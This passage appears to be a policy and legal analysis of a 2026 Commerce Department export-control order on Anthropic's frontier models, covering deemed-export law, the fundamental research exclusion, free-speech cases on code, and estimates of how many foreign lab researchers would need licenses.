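According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The second, 15 CFR 744.22, is a section of the EAR that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

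The military-intelligence ground is hard to apply to every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using such a ground to require licenses for every foreign person. Showing technology to a French researcher in San Francisco counts as an export to France, which is not one of the listed countries, so BIS would have to argue that she, or someone she dealt with, might pass the model to Chinese or Russian intelligence. That argument would be easier to make about a foreign company with many customers than about an employee the lab knows well. Even for a Chinese engineer, BIS would need some link to military intelligence beyond her citizenship. Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models in his letter.

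The emerging-technology ground has a procedural problem, because interim controls are for technology that the agencies have identified through section 4817's public interagency process. If the agencies had not identified these models, or a category that includes them, the Commerce Department would have to argue that it could send the notice first and identify the technology later. That is a strained reading of the statute, although an official facing an urgent threat might defend it.

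Both provisions also require something to control. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as technology under the EAR. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and refers to something else. Technology must also relate to an item, and Lutnick did not name one.

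The EAR also has an exception for software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have used it. The exception would help Anthropic much more with Fable 5, which anyone could buy, than with Mythos 5. It also creates a problem for the Commerce Department. If each user of a hosted model receives its technology, selling the model to the general public looks a lot like publishing that technology; if users don't receive it, Anthropic neither published it nor exported it to them.

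### Using a model and holding its weights

Most of the legal dispute is about whether a person who types a prompt into a model hosted on the company's servers has received a release of technology. The user gets an answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. The EAR's exclusion of object code and BIS's 2016 statement that potential access is not a release both favor the labs. So do three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which cover the remote use of software. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

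The government's best reply is probably that access to enough of a model's answers might amount to receiving some of its technology, because a competitor can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR does not count handing over object code as a deemed export. The analogy isn't exact, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing a program, but it shows that the regulations have allowed this kind of leakage before. The distillation argument is even harder to apply to a single employee who uses a model for her daily work.

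Officials could instead rely on the models' answers, some of which may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that this would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. The order would then be a precaution against answers the models had not yet produced. Harvard Law Review objects that this again confuses potential access with a release, and that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention their outputs.

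The government's case is stronger for weights. Someone who copies them can run the model anywhere with enough computing power. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Since a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, a control on them would affect foreign persons on the lab's staff who handle the weights, but not ordinary customers.

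The order's legal argument was therefore weakest for customers, where it did the most commercial damage, and strongest for some of Anthropic's own staff. A lawful control on foreign researchers' access to weights would be much easier to write than one on foreign use of a chatbot, and easier to defend in court. However, a lab could respond by keeping most foreign staff away from the weights and letting them use the model through an internal interface, as customers do. To stop them using it at all, officials would also have to show that the law lets them control hosted access.

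Rozenshtein adds that a control on weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. Anthropic trained its new classifier within about two and a half weeks, and the order applied to its foreign staff for most of that time. The number of them who would normally have worked on that fix is not public.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under its control. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Congress had not enacted it when BIS issued its chip rule in November. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, which the June letter appears to rely on. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and courts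 tend to give little weight to bills that never became law. If Congress enacted it, BIS would have a much better basis for stopping foreign researchers from using a lab's model over a network, but it would still have to show that the model was an item under its control.

Harvard Law Review finds the Treasury Department's sanctions powers a worse basis than export law. Officials have already used those powers against some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Treasury's sanctions office also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter, so officials would lose the speed that made export law attractive.

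### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether it had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to. They requested answers by 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

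Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also invoked the protection for informational materials. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

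Legion would have had a hard time winning even with a good reading of the regulations. ECRA exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. So a company can't ask a judge to strike down an export control because the department ignored evidence or acted unreasonably. It can still argue that the control violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech, or that the department acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it.

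Judges seldom accept the argument that an agency exceeded its powers. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, which would have heard any appeal in Legion's case, refused to suspend the department's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker. The court required the company to show that officials had plainly gone beyond their authority and broken a clear, mandatory prohibition in the statute, and it could not. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court stressed that such claims rarely succeed. A plaintiff who showed only that BIS had given "release" a doubtful meaning might well lose under the standard applied to Esquel.

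A lab that sued over a lasting refusal to license its staff would face the same obstacles, but its dispute, unlike Legion's, would continue long enough for a court to decide. If officials had limited the control to weights, the lab would lose its best argument about the meaning of "release" and would depend more on constitutional claims, or on showing that BIS had skipped a step that ECRA requires.

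### Whether officials have done it again

The government's later dealings with labs over new models have mostly been cooperative, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, without a known license requirement. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for companies to work with it before releasing powerful models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before release does not slow development at the frontier. That seems right for restrictions on customers, since the lab's researchers go on using the model, but a restriction that includes the lab's own staff could slow development more.

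It is hard to rule out that BIS sent a second letter of this kind by December 2026, because is-informed letters are confidential. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic announced it and had to explain why two popular products had stopped working. If a letter covered only a lab's internal use of an unreleased model, foreign researchers would lose access, but outsiders might not hear about it unless the company or an employee told them.

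## Working out what the research exclusion leaves uncontrolled

Two provisions of the EAR put information outside the regulations, so a new control on AI technology would not apply to that information unless BIS also changed the provisions. One covers information that is already public. The other, the fundamental research exclusion, covers research results that their authors are free to publish. Together they exempt nearly all university work on AI. They don't exempt methods that a frontier lab keeps secret, but labs also publish papers, and some release model weights. That information can become exempt on the day the company decides to publish it.

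### What counts as fundamental research

The exclusion, section 734.8 of the EAR (*"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*), applies when the researchers intend to publish the technology or software. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Basic and applied work both qualify. Work at a company can also qualify, because *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) merged BIS's separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and businesses. BIS still presumes that university research qualifies, but the facts can rebut the presumption.

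Research counts as "intended to be published" only if the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. Under BIS's guidance, research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

Research can be reviewed before publication without losing the exclusion, but only for a few purposes. A patent review is acceptable if it delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies may run clearance systems for their own scientists. If a company can stop publication to protect its competitive position, the results stay subject to the EAR until it gives up that power.

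Under section 734.7 of the U.S. export regulations (*Published*, eCFR), information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. The section also covers a manuscript that its author sends to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or other researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it.

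The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology that researchers are given to do the work. Suppose a chip company lends a university group confidential specifications for an advanced processor. The group's findings can be outside the EAR while the specifications remain under it, and a Chinese student in the group may need a license to read them. BIS reasoned in 2016 that research falls outside the regulations because it is intended for publication, and nobody intends to publish the specifications.

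The definition comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. His administration feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences panel had found in 1982 that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of the losses. The directive therefore made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify information where national security required control.

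NSDD-189 would be little help to a frontier lab challenging a license requirement. It concerns federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it allows restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for. BIS has interpreted that phrase to include the export-control statutes.

### The fight over tighter rules

BIS settled on much of this interpretation during a dispute that began in March 2004. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General argued in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) that the rule missed too many foreign researchers. It recommended that BIS look at a researcher's country of birth, regardless of later citizenship. A Canadian engineer born in China would then have needed a license for any technology that required one for China.

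The watchdog also wanted to widen the definition of "use" technology, the know-how for using a controlled item. The EAR defined use as "operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing", and some BIS officials took the "and" to mean that all six were required. Under the watchdog's version, any one would have been enough. A student who learned only how to operate a controlled instrument could have needed a license, even in a project whose results were free for anyone to read.

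At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department research agency, the inspectors found a controlled machine tool in a laboratory that typically hosted about 45 foreign guest researchers. It was unclear which of them had access to the tool or its manual. NIST officials hadn't realized that technology for using controlled equipment could require a license during fundamental research.

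The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, and the Association of American Universities replied in *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) that the proposals would destroy the exclusion in practice. The control list included ordinary research equipment such as GPS devices and fermenters. Universities would have had to find every such item, work out which students needed licenses, and keep students without a required license away from it, although shops sold some controlled equipment without any such checks.

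BIS asked for public comment in March 2005 and received 311 responses, including submissions from 88 academic institutions. Almost all the responses that discussed the country-of-birth test opposed it. Some companies warned that it could make them violate anti-discrimination and privacy laws in the United States and abroad. BIS withdrew the proposals in a Federal Register notice on 31 May 2006. It reasoned that citizenship or permanent residency, unlike birthplace, is a choice that declares an allegiance. It also kept the requirement for all six "use" activities, because someone who learned all six would know enough to copy or improve the equipment.

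FAS, a science-policy organization, called the withdrawal a victory for academic researchers, but BIS maintained that a researcher could still need a license if controlled technology was transferred during the work, whether or not the results were published.

The "use" ruling would also help a frontier lab less than it helped universities. An engineer who only runs jobs on a cluster of controlled chips hasn't received all six kinds of know-how, so she needs no license on that ground. But a control meant to slow AI research would cover technology for developing models, to which the six-part test doesn't apply.

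BIS gave the wider questions to a Deemed Export Advisory Committee led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin. In its December 2007 report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*, the committee concluded that the system no longer served its purpose. It found that even perfect American controls would not keep most scientific knowledge from enemies, who could get it elsewhere. The committee wanted the government to build "high walls" around a small number of militarily important technologies and leave most of the rest alone.

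Its replacement was a seven-step process. Officials would first assess the researcher's probable loyalty and refuse the application if they found a tie to a country of concern. They would also normally refuse access to classified information or to knowledge with a truly significant military use. Researchers would need no license for fundamental research or for knowledge that was readily available abroad. A company or university that had qualified as a "trusted entity" could then decide which staff received the remaining technology, subject to annual audits. Officials would consider the few remaining cases individually. Outside experts would also review the control list every year, and anyone who wanted to keep an item on it would have to justify doing so.

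The trusted-entity step would have made the deemed-export rule almost useless for slowing a company. A frontier lab that qualified could have cleared its own foreign staff for all but the most sensitive technology, unless officials were willing to revoke its status.

The committee moved partway toward the Inspector General's position on nationality. It proposed that officials consider a person's birthplace, earlier countries of residence and conduct along with present citizenship. Burns (2007) noted on an export-law blog that the report left unclear whether green-card holders would stay exempt. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, twelve business organizations questioned whether the recommendations were practical (National Foreign Trade Council, 2008), and BIS asked for public comment in May 2008. BIS didn't adopt the committee's approach to nationality, and in 2016 it wrote its existing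 citizenship test into the EAR instead.

### Four cases at the edge of the exclusion

If BIS created a new entry for the training methods, code and weights of advanced models and did not exempt deemed exports, the two provisions would determine which conversations in American AI research needed a license.

A professor and her Chinese doctoral student are writing a paper on a new way to train language models, and no sponsor can stop them from publishing it. They need no license, however advanced the method. The research exclusion depends on whether they are free to publish, so it probably covers their failed experiments and unfinished code too. But if a frontier lab lends them unreleased weights under a confidentiality agreement, the weights are controlled, and the student needs a license before she copies them. Her findings can stay outside the EAR if the lab only checks that the paper doesn't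 disclose the weights. If the lab can veto the findings themselves, the exclusion no longer applies to them.

A frontier lab's secret training method is the easiest case, because the exclusion clearly does not apply. The method becomes subject to the EAR once the lab decides to keep it proprietary. The Chinese engineer in San Francisco would then need a license to read it or hear a colleague explain it. If she had invented it herself, the lab would presumably have released nothing to her, but she would need a license to see her colleagues' later work on it.

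A lab paper awaiting internal approval is a harder case. If the approval committee can reject papers that would help competitors, the authors are not yet free to publish, and a foreign co-author would need a license to see her American colleagues' share of the results. She would no longer need one once the committee approved the paper, even if it appeared online a month later. The lab might argue that it sponsors its own staff's research and is entitled to review it. That argument works if the committee only removes confidential information that the lab gave the authors, but not if it can hold back the results.

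The lab could avoid the problem by approving projects for publication at the outset and giving up its veto. It might do so for safety research or evaluation methods, where it expects to publish anyway. It would be much less willing to promise publication before it knew whether a project had produced a better way to train models.

Weights that a company plans to release openly can also change status on release. Once anyone may download them and pass them on, they are published and outside the EAR. BIS has explained that copyright does not affect this status, so ordinary license terms should not either, but a term forbidding users to share the weights might.

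Before a company releases its model's weights, a plan to release them is probably not enough for the exclusion to apply. If the company will decide after its safety tests, its researchers are not yet free to publish, so foreign staff who copied the weights during those tests would need licenses. A firm commitment to release would help, but the research would still have to be of a kind whose results people ordinarily publish, which would be difficult to show if the company meant to keep its training code and data secret. Voluntary government review adds some uncertainty because the regulation treats research as intended for publication once the researchers release it in line with that review, but does not clearly settle its status while the review is under way.

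The rules also leave a gap for stolen weights. In 2016 a commenter pointed out that the definition of "published" did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and noted that other laws deal with such cases. It is therefore unclear whether a lab would still need a license to show its foreign staff a model after a thief had posted it online.

### Would labs publish to escape the control?

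A lab could free its foreign staff from a license requirement by publishing the controlled method, so the requirement might encourage labs to give away their secrets. A lab can post most unclassified technology without asking BIS first. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a loophole, because a site might be obscure and a file might stay up only briefly, but BIS confirmed that published information is not subject to the EAR.

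Publishing a method would usually hurt a lab far more than complying with the control. Publishing would permanently give the method to competitors, including those in China, while complying would only cut off some employees' access to it. The methods BIS would most want to control are also likely to be the ones that give a lab its lead, so companies that spend billions of dollars training models are unlikely to publish those methods to keep part of a team together.

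The incentive to publish would matter more for work that is barely worth keeping secret, such as tools that competitors have already reproduced or the weights of an older model. A lab with many foreign researchers might publish more of this work than it does now. Smaller labs would then get useful methods for free, which would slightly speed up AI development and work against any attempt at a slowdown. The control would restrict companies that already release their models openly less than those that keep them closed.

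BIS could remove the incentive by continuing to control certain AI technology after it is published. The exclusion is a regulation, and BIS has already made exceptions to it. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets separate conditions. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under the EAR, even if they are on the open internet. A similar exception for advanced model weights would be easy to draft, but it would invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

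### Free speech and code

According to the Harvard Law Review, the exception for widely available information expresses First Amendment values. It is less certain how far the Constitution requires the exception, and the leading case set no lasting precedent.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech. After the Commerce Department took over encryption controls, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. It treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, which courts very rarely accept. The panel objected that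 officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules for publicly available encryption code, and the appeals court never issued a final ruling. BIS's encryption rules still reflect the arguments of that period, in that a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR but the same code in electronic form can be.

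The Sixth Circuit gave a more lasting answer in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a suit by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court reasoned that code also makes computers do things, so the government may regulate it if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. A year later the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

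Litigation over the gun files has not settled the question either. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the State Department's restrictions on posting them while the case continued, because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the publisher. It did not decide whether the restrictions were constitutional. A later injunction kept some of the files under State Department control until an appeals court vacated it. Commerce then announced in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) that it had taken them over. States that wanted stricter controls had sued for that injunction, so the case did not test the publisher's right to speak.

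Under these decisions, a ban on publishing training code would be the hardest AI control to defend, since researchers read code to understand a method. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because they are useful mainly for running on a computer. A company could answer that open weights let outside scientists study how models work. A court might accept that and still uphold a narrow restriction if the government showed that the model was dangerous and that a less sweeping rule would not work.

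Denying a deemed-export license is easier to justify than banning publication, because it stops the lab from giving technology to a particular employee but leaves the lab free to publish. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the government could require a license before an American company gave a French firm technical help with missile components, but it limited the requirement to information significantly and directly related to weapons. Most AI training methods are only loosely connected to any particular weapon, so a lab could reasonably argue that a broad control went too far.

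The government's reason for refusing the license would matter too. Keeping a dangerous technique from a foreign military is a recognized interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. If the record showed that officials refused licenses to slow research, the lab could argue that they were restricting conversations between scientists because of the discoveries those conversations might produce. A judge would be much less likely to accept slowing research as an interest unrelated to speech.

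## Counting the researchers who would need a license

Even a control that survived every court challenge would affect only staff who are foreign persons, and no frontier lab publishes how many it employs. Articles about AI talent often report that about 70% of leading American AI researchers come from abroad. The share of a lab's technical staff who would need a license is probably less than half that, because the 70% includes people who have held green cards or American passports for decades.

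The labs could easily count the researchers who would need a license. Every American employer keeps a Form I-9 for each worker, on which the worker attests to being a citizen, a permanent resident or someone else with permission to work. A lab could count the last group and subtract the refugees and asylees. But company-level figures aren't public, as Just Security notes. The day after the June order, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but gave no number. Outsiders can't easily build the figure from government records either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has described federal immigration data as fragmentary and difficult to merge.

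### Born abroad, educated abroad, or a foreign person

Writers on AI talent use several descriptions almost interchangeably, although only one of them decides who needs a license.

Foreign-born researchers include people who have become American citizens, and the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to them. According to the Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's list of top AI startups had an immigrant founder. One of its examples is Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was born in South Africa and has been an American citizen since 2002.

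Foreign-educated researchers went to school or university abroad, and some are Americans who took a degree in Toronto or London. A foreign national is anyone who isn't a citizen. Only the EAR's narrower category, "foreign person", matters for licensing. Someone who moved from Chengdu to California as a child and now has a green card is foreign-born and a foreign national, but she isn't foreign-educated and doesn't need a license.

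Financial Express mixed up these categories in its list of Anthropic staff whom the June order might lock out. The list included a researcher who the article said held "EB-1 visa status". EB-1 is a category of green card, so if the description was accurate, he was probably not a foreign person.

### Where the 70% comes from

CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023, found that at least 152 of 217 leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. The 217 were those who ranked in the top 100 for AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, for citations, or for h-index, a measure that combines the two. CSET searched their public profiles and counted anyone with a foreign birthplace, high school or degree.

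CSET expressly makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. Its sample is also very different from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74% of the 217 researchers worked mainly at universities while publishing. Most of the foreign group were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, so nearly all of them have had time to get a green card. The 100 most-cited researchers are a somewhat better match, because 61 of them worked in industry. Of those 100, 69 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. So 70% is a reasonable guess at the share of the field's established leaders who came from abroad, but it is little help in estimating how many would need a license.

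### MacroPolo's tracker, and a version to avoid

The other common source, the Global AI Talent Tracker, uses a younger sample. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, studied authors whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference and the second covered 867 from 2022. MacroPolo assigned each author to the country where they earned their undergraduate degree.

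*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in 2019, 31% of authors at American institutions had American undergraduate degrees, 27% had Chinese ones, and 11% each had degrees from India and Europe. For 2022, *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (ITIF, 2025) gives 37% American and 38% Chinese. These figures agree with the original source, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which gives combined American and Chinese shares of 58% for 2019 and 75% for 2022. The share with foreign undergraduate degrees was therefore 69% in 2019 and 63% in 2022. The drop could be chance, because MacroPolo's margin of error was 7 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for parts of it.

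The undergraduate degree is a poor guide to legal status, and MacroPolo added to the confusion by calling researchers who work outside the country of their degree "foreign nationals". Many of them have since become permanent residents or citizens of the country where they work. Relying on the degree can also miss foreign researchers. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but was an undergraduate at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American.

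The sample also includes graduate students, most of whom hold visas but don't work at labs. According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), sending home every international student would have cut the American pool by nearly 20%. Without those students, about 60% of the remaining researchers in the 2019 sample had foreign undergraduate degrees, and their immigration status is unknown.

Newer figures that circulate under MacroPolo's name are probably unreliable. Just Security reports that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences did their undergraduate studies in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers work at American institutions. The same numbers appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page labeled version 3.0 on MacroPolo's archive site. But when MacroPolo closed, it announced on that site that it would publish no new work there.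 Another page on the site, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, is dated June 2020 but cites results from a 2024 conference.

Version 3.0 describes its 4,622 researchers as all the authors at three conferences that together accepted 9,087 papers, which is hardly possible because most AI papers have several authors. It also puts the share of top China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 at 16%, whereas MacroPolo's 2020 article put it at 34%. The 2022 edition is therefore the latest one worth using. In that edition, the Chinese share is 38% at American institutions and 47% among all authors worldwide.

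### Evidence from the labs themselves

Reports about particular labs usually describe researchers' origins too. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times article that Low (2025) reposted on his blog. Researchers far enough along in their careers to be recruited for an elite team may well have had green cards for years.

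Visa filings come closer to the count an official would want. Before an employer can petition for an H-1B worker, the Department of Labor must certify an application stating the job and its pay. Between the first three months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026).

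The number of these filings differs from the number of foreign staff. NFAP's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) notes that some certified applications never lead to an approved petition. Applications also cover promotions and transfers, so one person can account for several over the years. But one application can also cover several positions. In the first half of fiscal 2026, employers requested about 479,000 positions in about 198,000 applications, according to the Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026). The filings also leave out everyone on other visas, including AI researchers on O-1 visas for people of extraordinary ability and on the student visas with which many new graduates start work.

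The filings do show that labs were relying more on visa holders in 2026, while larger companies were cutting back. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which mostly affected workers still abroad. Amazon, Google and Microsoft then filed far fewer applications, while the labs could easily afford the fee, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026). A federal judge in Boston struck the fee down in June 2026, although a court in Washington had upheld it.

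The lowest estimate, from the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, is that H-1B workers make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce. The group estimated the AI share of H-1B approvals from employers' filings and assumed that each worker stays for six years. That figure is too low for a frontier lab, because it covers only one visa category and includes AI jobs at ordinary companies, which recruit much less from doctoral programs. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in the last decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026), so a lab that hires mostly new graduates will have many visa holders.

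### How a researcher stops needing a license

Most foreign researchers at American labs need a license only until they get a green card. A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate in California usually works on her student visa at first, then moves to an H-1B or O-1 visa while her employer sponsors her green card. She can normally apply for citizenship five years after she gets it, but becoming a citizen has no further effect on licensing. Naturalization therefore reduces the number of foreign nationals at a lab but not the number of "foreign persons", which already excludes green card holders.

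How long a researcher waits for a green card depends mainly on where she was born. Congress limits the number of employment-based green cards each year, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them. Applicants from India and China far exceed that share, so they usually wait longer than applicants from countries such as France or Brazil. In 2022, CSET put the wait in the EB-2 category, for people with advanced degrees, at about four years for Chinese applicants and at least 11 for Indians. It also cited a Cato Institute projection that Indians who joined the queue in 2018 would wait 54 years. These figures are now four years old. EB-1, the category for outstanding researchers, is usually faster, so the best-known scientists tend to wait less.

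Green-card law and export law can treat the same person differently. A Canadian citizen born in Mumbai waits in the Indian green-card queue but counts as Canadian under the EAR. If a control required licenses only for China, he would not need one, however long he waited. A Chinese citizen in the queue would need a license until she got her green card, even if the government had approved her employer's petition years before.

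Most Chinese researchers who stay seem likely to get green cards. CSET found that 91% of Chinese students who earn AI doctorates in the United States are still in the country five years after graduating. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in late 2025. Of those 87, 41 worked at companies and only six were still doctoral students or postdocs. Six years is longer than Chinese applicants typically wait for a green card, so many of the 41 probably need no license today, although talent surveys still count them as Chinese.

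A lab that expected a control could sponsor green cards for its foreign staff as soon as they joined, using the EB-1 category wherever possible. Most Europeans might have green cards within two or three years. Chinese researchers might wait perhaps six, and Indians might not get them within the life of the policy. The lab could also hire more citizens and green-card holders. That would help immediately, but it would exclude much of the pool of new doctorates, and choosing people by citizenship can break employment-discrimination law. Because sponsorship takes years, announcing a control several years ahead would give labs time to escape much of it. The June 2026 order has already given labs a reason to start sponsoring staff.

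### Which labs are most exposed

Two labs of the same size and quality could differ greatly in their exposure to license denials. One that has grown slowly over 20 years and kept its people would have many immigrants but few visa holders. One that doubled its staff in the last two years by hiring new doctorates might have as many immigrants, most of them on visas. Denials would also affect some of its teams more than others, because new graduates often end up on the same teams.

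Limited evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the second case and Google to the first. Both startups have grown quickly and sharply increased their visa filings. In fiscal 2025 Google received 1,050 approvals for first-time H-1B workers and Meta received 1,555, according to Storyboard18's *AI drive pushes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to top*, although Google's parent company employs more than twice as many people as Meta. Those numbers cover whole companies, and most of the workers were probably not building frontier models.

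Offices abroad also matter. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, so a worldwide license requirement could affect Google more there than in California.

### Three estimates

Without company figures, the share of researchers who would need a license can be estimated from green-card waiting times. The calculation starts with 100 technical staff in the United States whose origins match MacroPolo's 2019 sample, the latest with a usable breakdown: 31 with American undergraduate degrees, 27 with Chinese ones, 11 with Indian ones and 31 from elsewhere. It assumes that a foreign researcher takes two years after graduating to get a green-card application under way. Adding CSET's waiting times gives about 6 years on visas for a Chinese researcher and 13 for an Indian one. The calculation assumes 3 years for other foreign researchers.

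If the staff left university at an even rate over some period, the share of each group still on visas is the time its members spend on visas divided by the length of that period, up to 100%. For example, if that period was the last 12 years, half of the 27 Chinese researchers would still need a license.

| Staff graduated over the last | Chinese | Indian | Other foreign | Total per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
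| 25 years | 6.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 12 years | 13.5 | 11 | 7.8 | 32 |
| 8 years | 20.3 | 11 | 11.6 | 43 |

The low estimate, that 15% of researchers would need a license, fits a lab with many experienced researchers or one that has sponsored green cards early for years. Most researchers at such a lab might still be foreign-born, but most of those would be permanent residents or citizens. A share much below 15% is unlikely at a lab that keeps recruiting from American doctoral programs.

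The middle estimate is that 30% of technical staff would need a license at a lab with a mix of new graduates and mid-career researchers. This is slightly below the calculated figure because some researchers get green cards faster, through EB-1 or by marrying a citizen. If the staff resembled the 2019 sample, fewer than half of those needing a license would be Chinese, so a control aimed only at China would cover about 13% of technical staff. With the larger Chinese share in MacroPolo's 2022 sample, it would cover about 19%.

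The high estimate is 45%, for a lab that has expanded quickly by hiring people straight from university. The calculation gives 43%, but the estimate is slightly higher because nearly 60% of students in recent doctoral classes were international, and few of them would have green cards yet. A single young team could exceed 45%, but a whole lab could do so only if it had hardly any experienced staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably somewhere between the middle and high estimates.

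## Deciding applications and keeping unlicensed staff from controlled work

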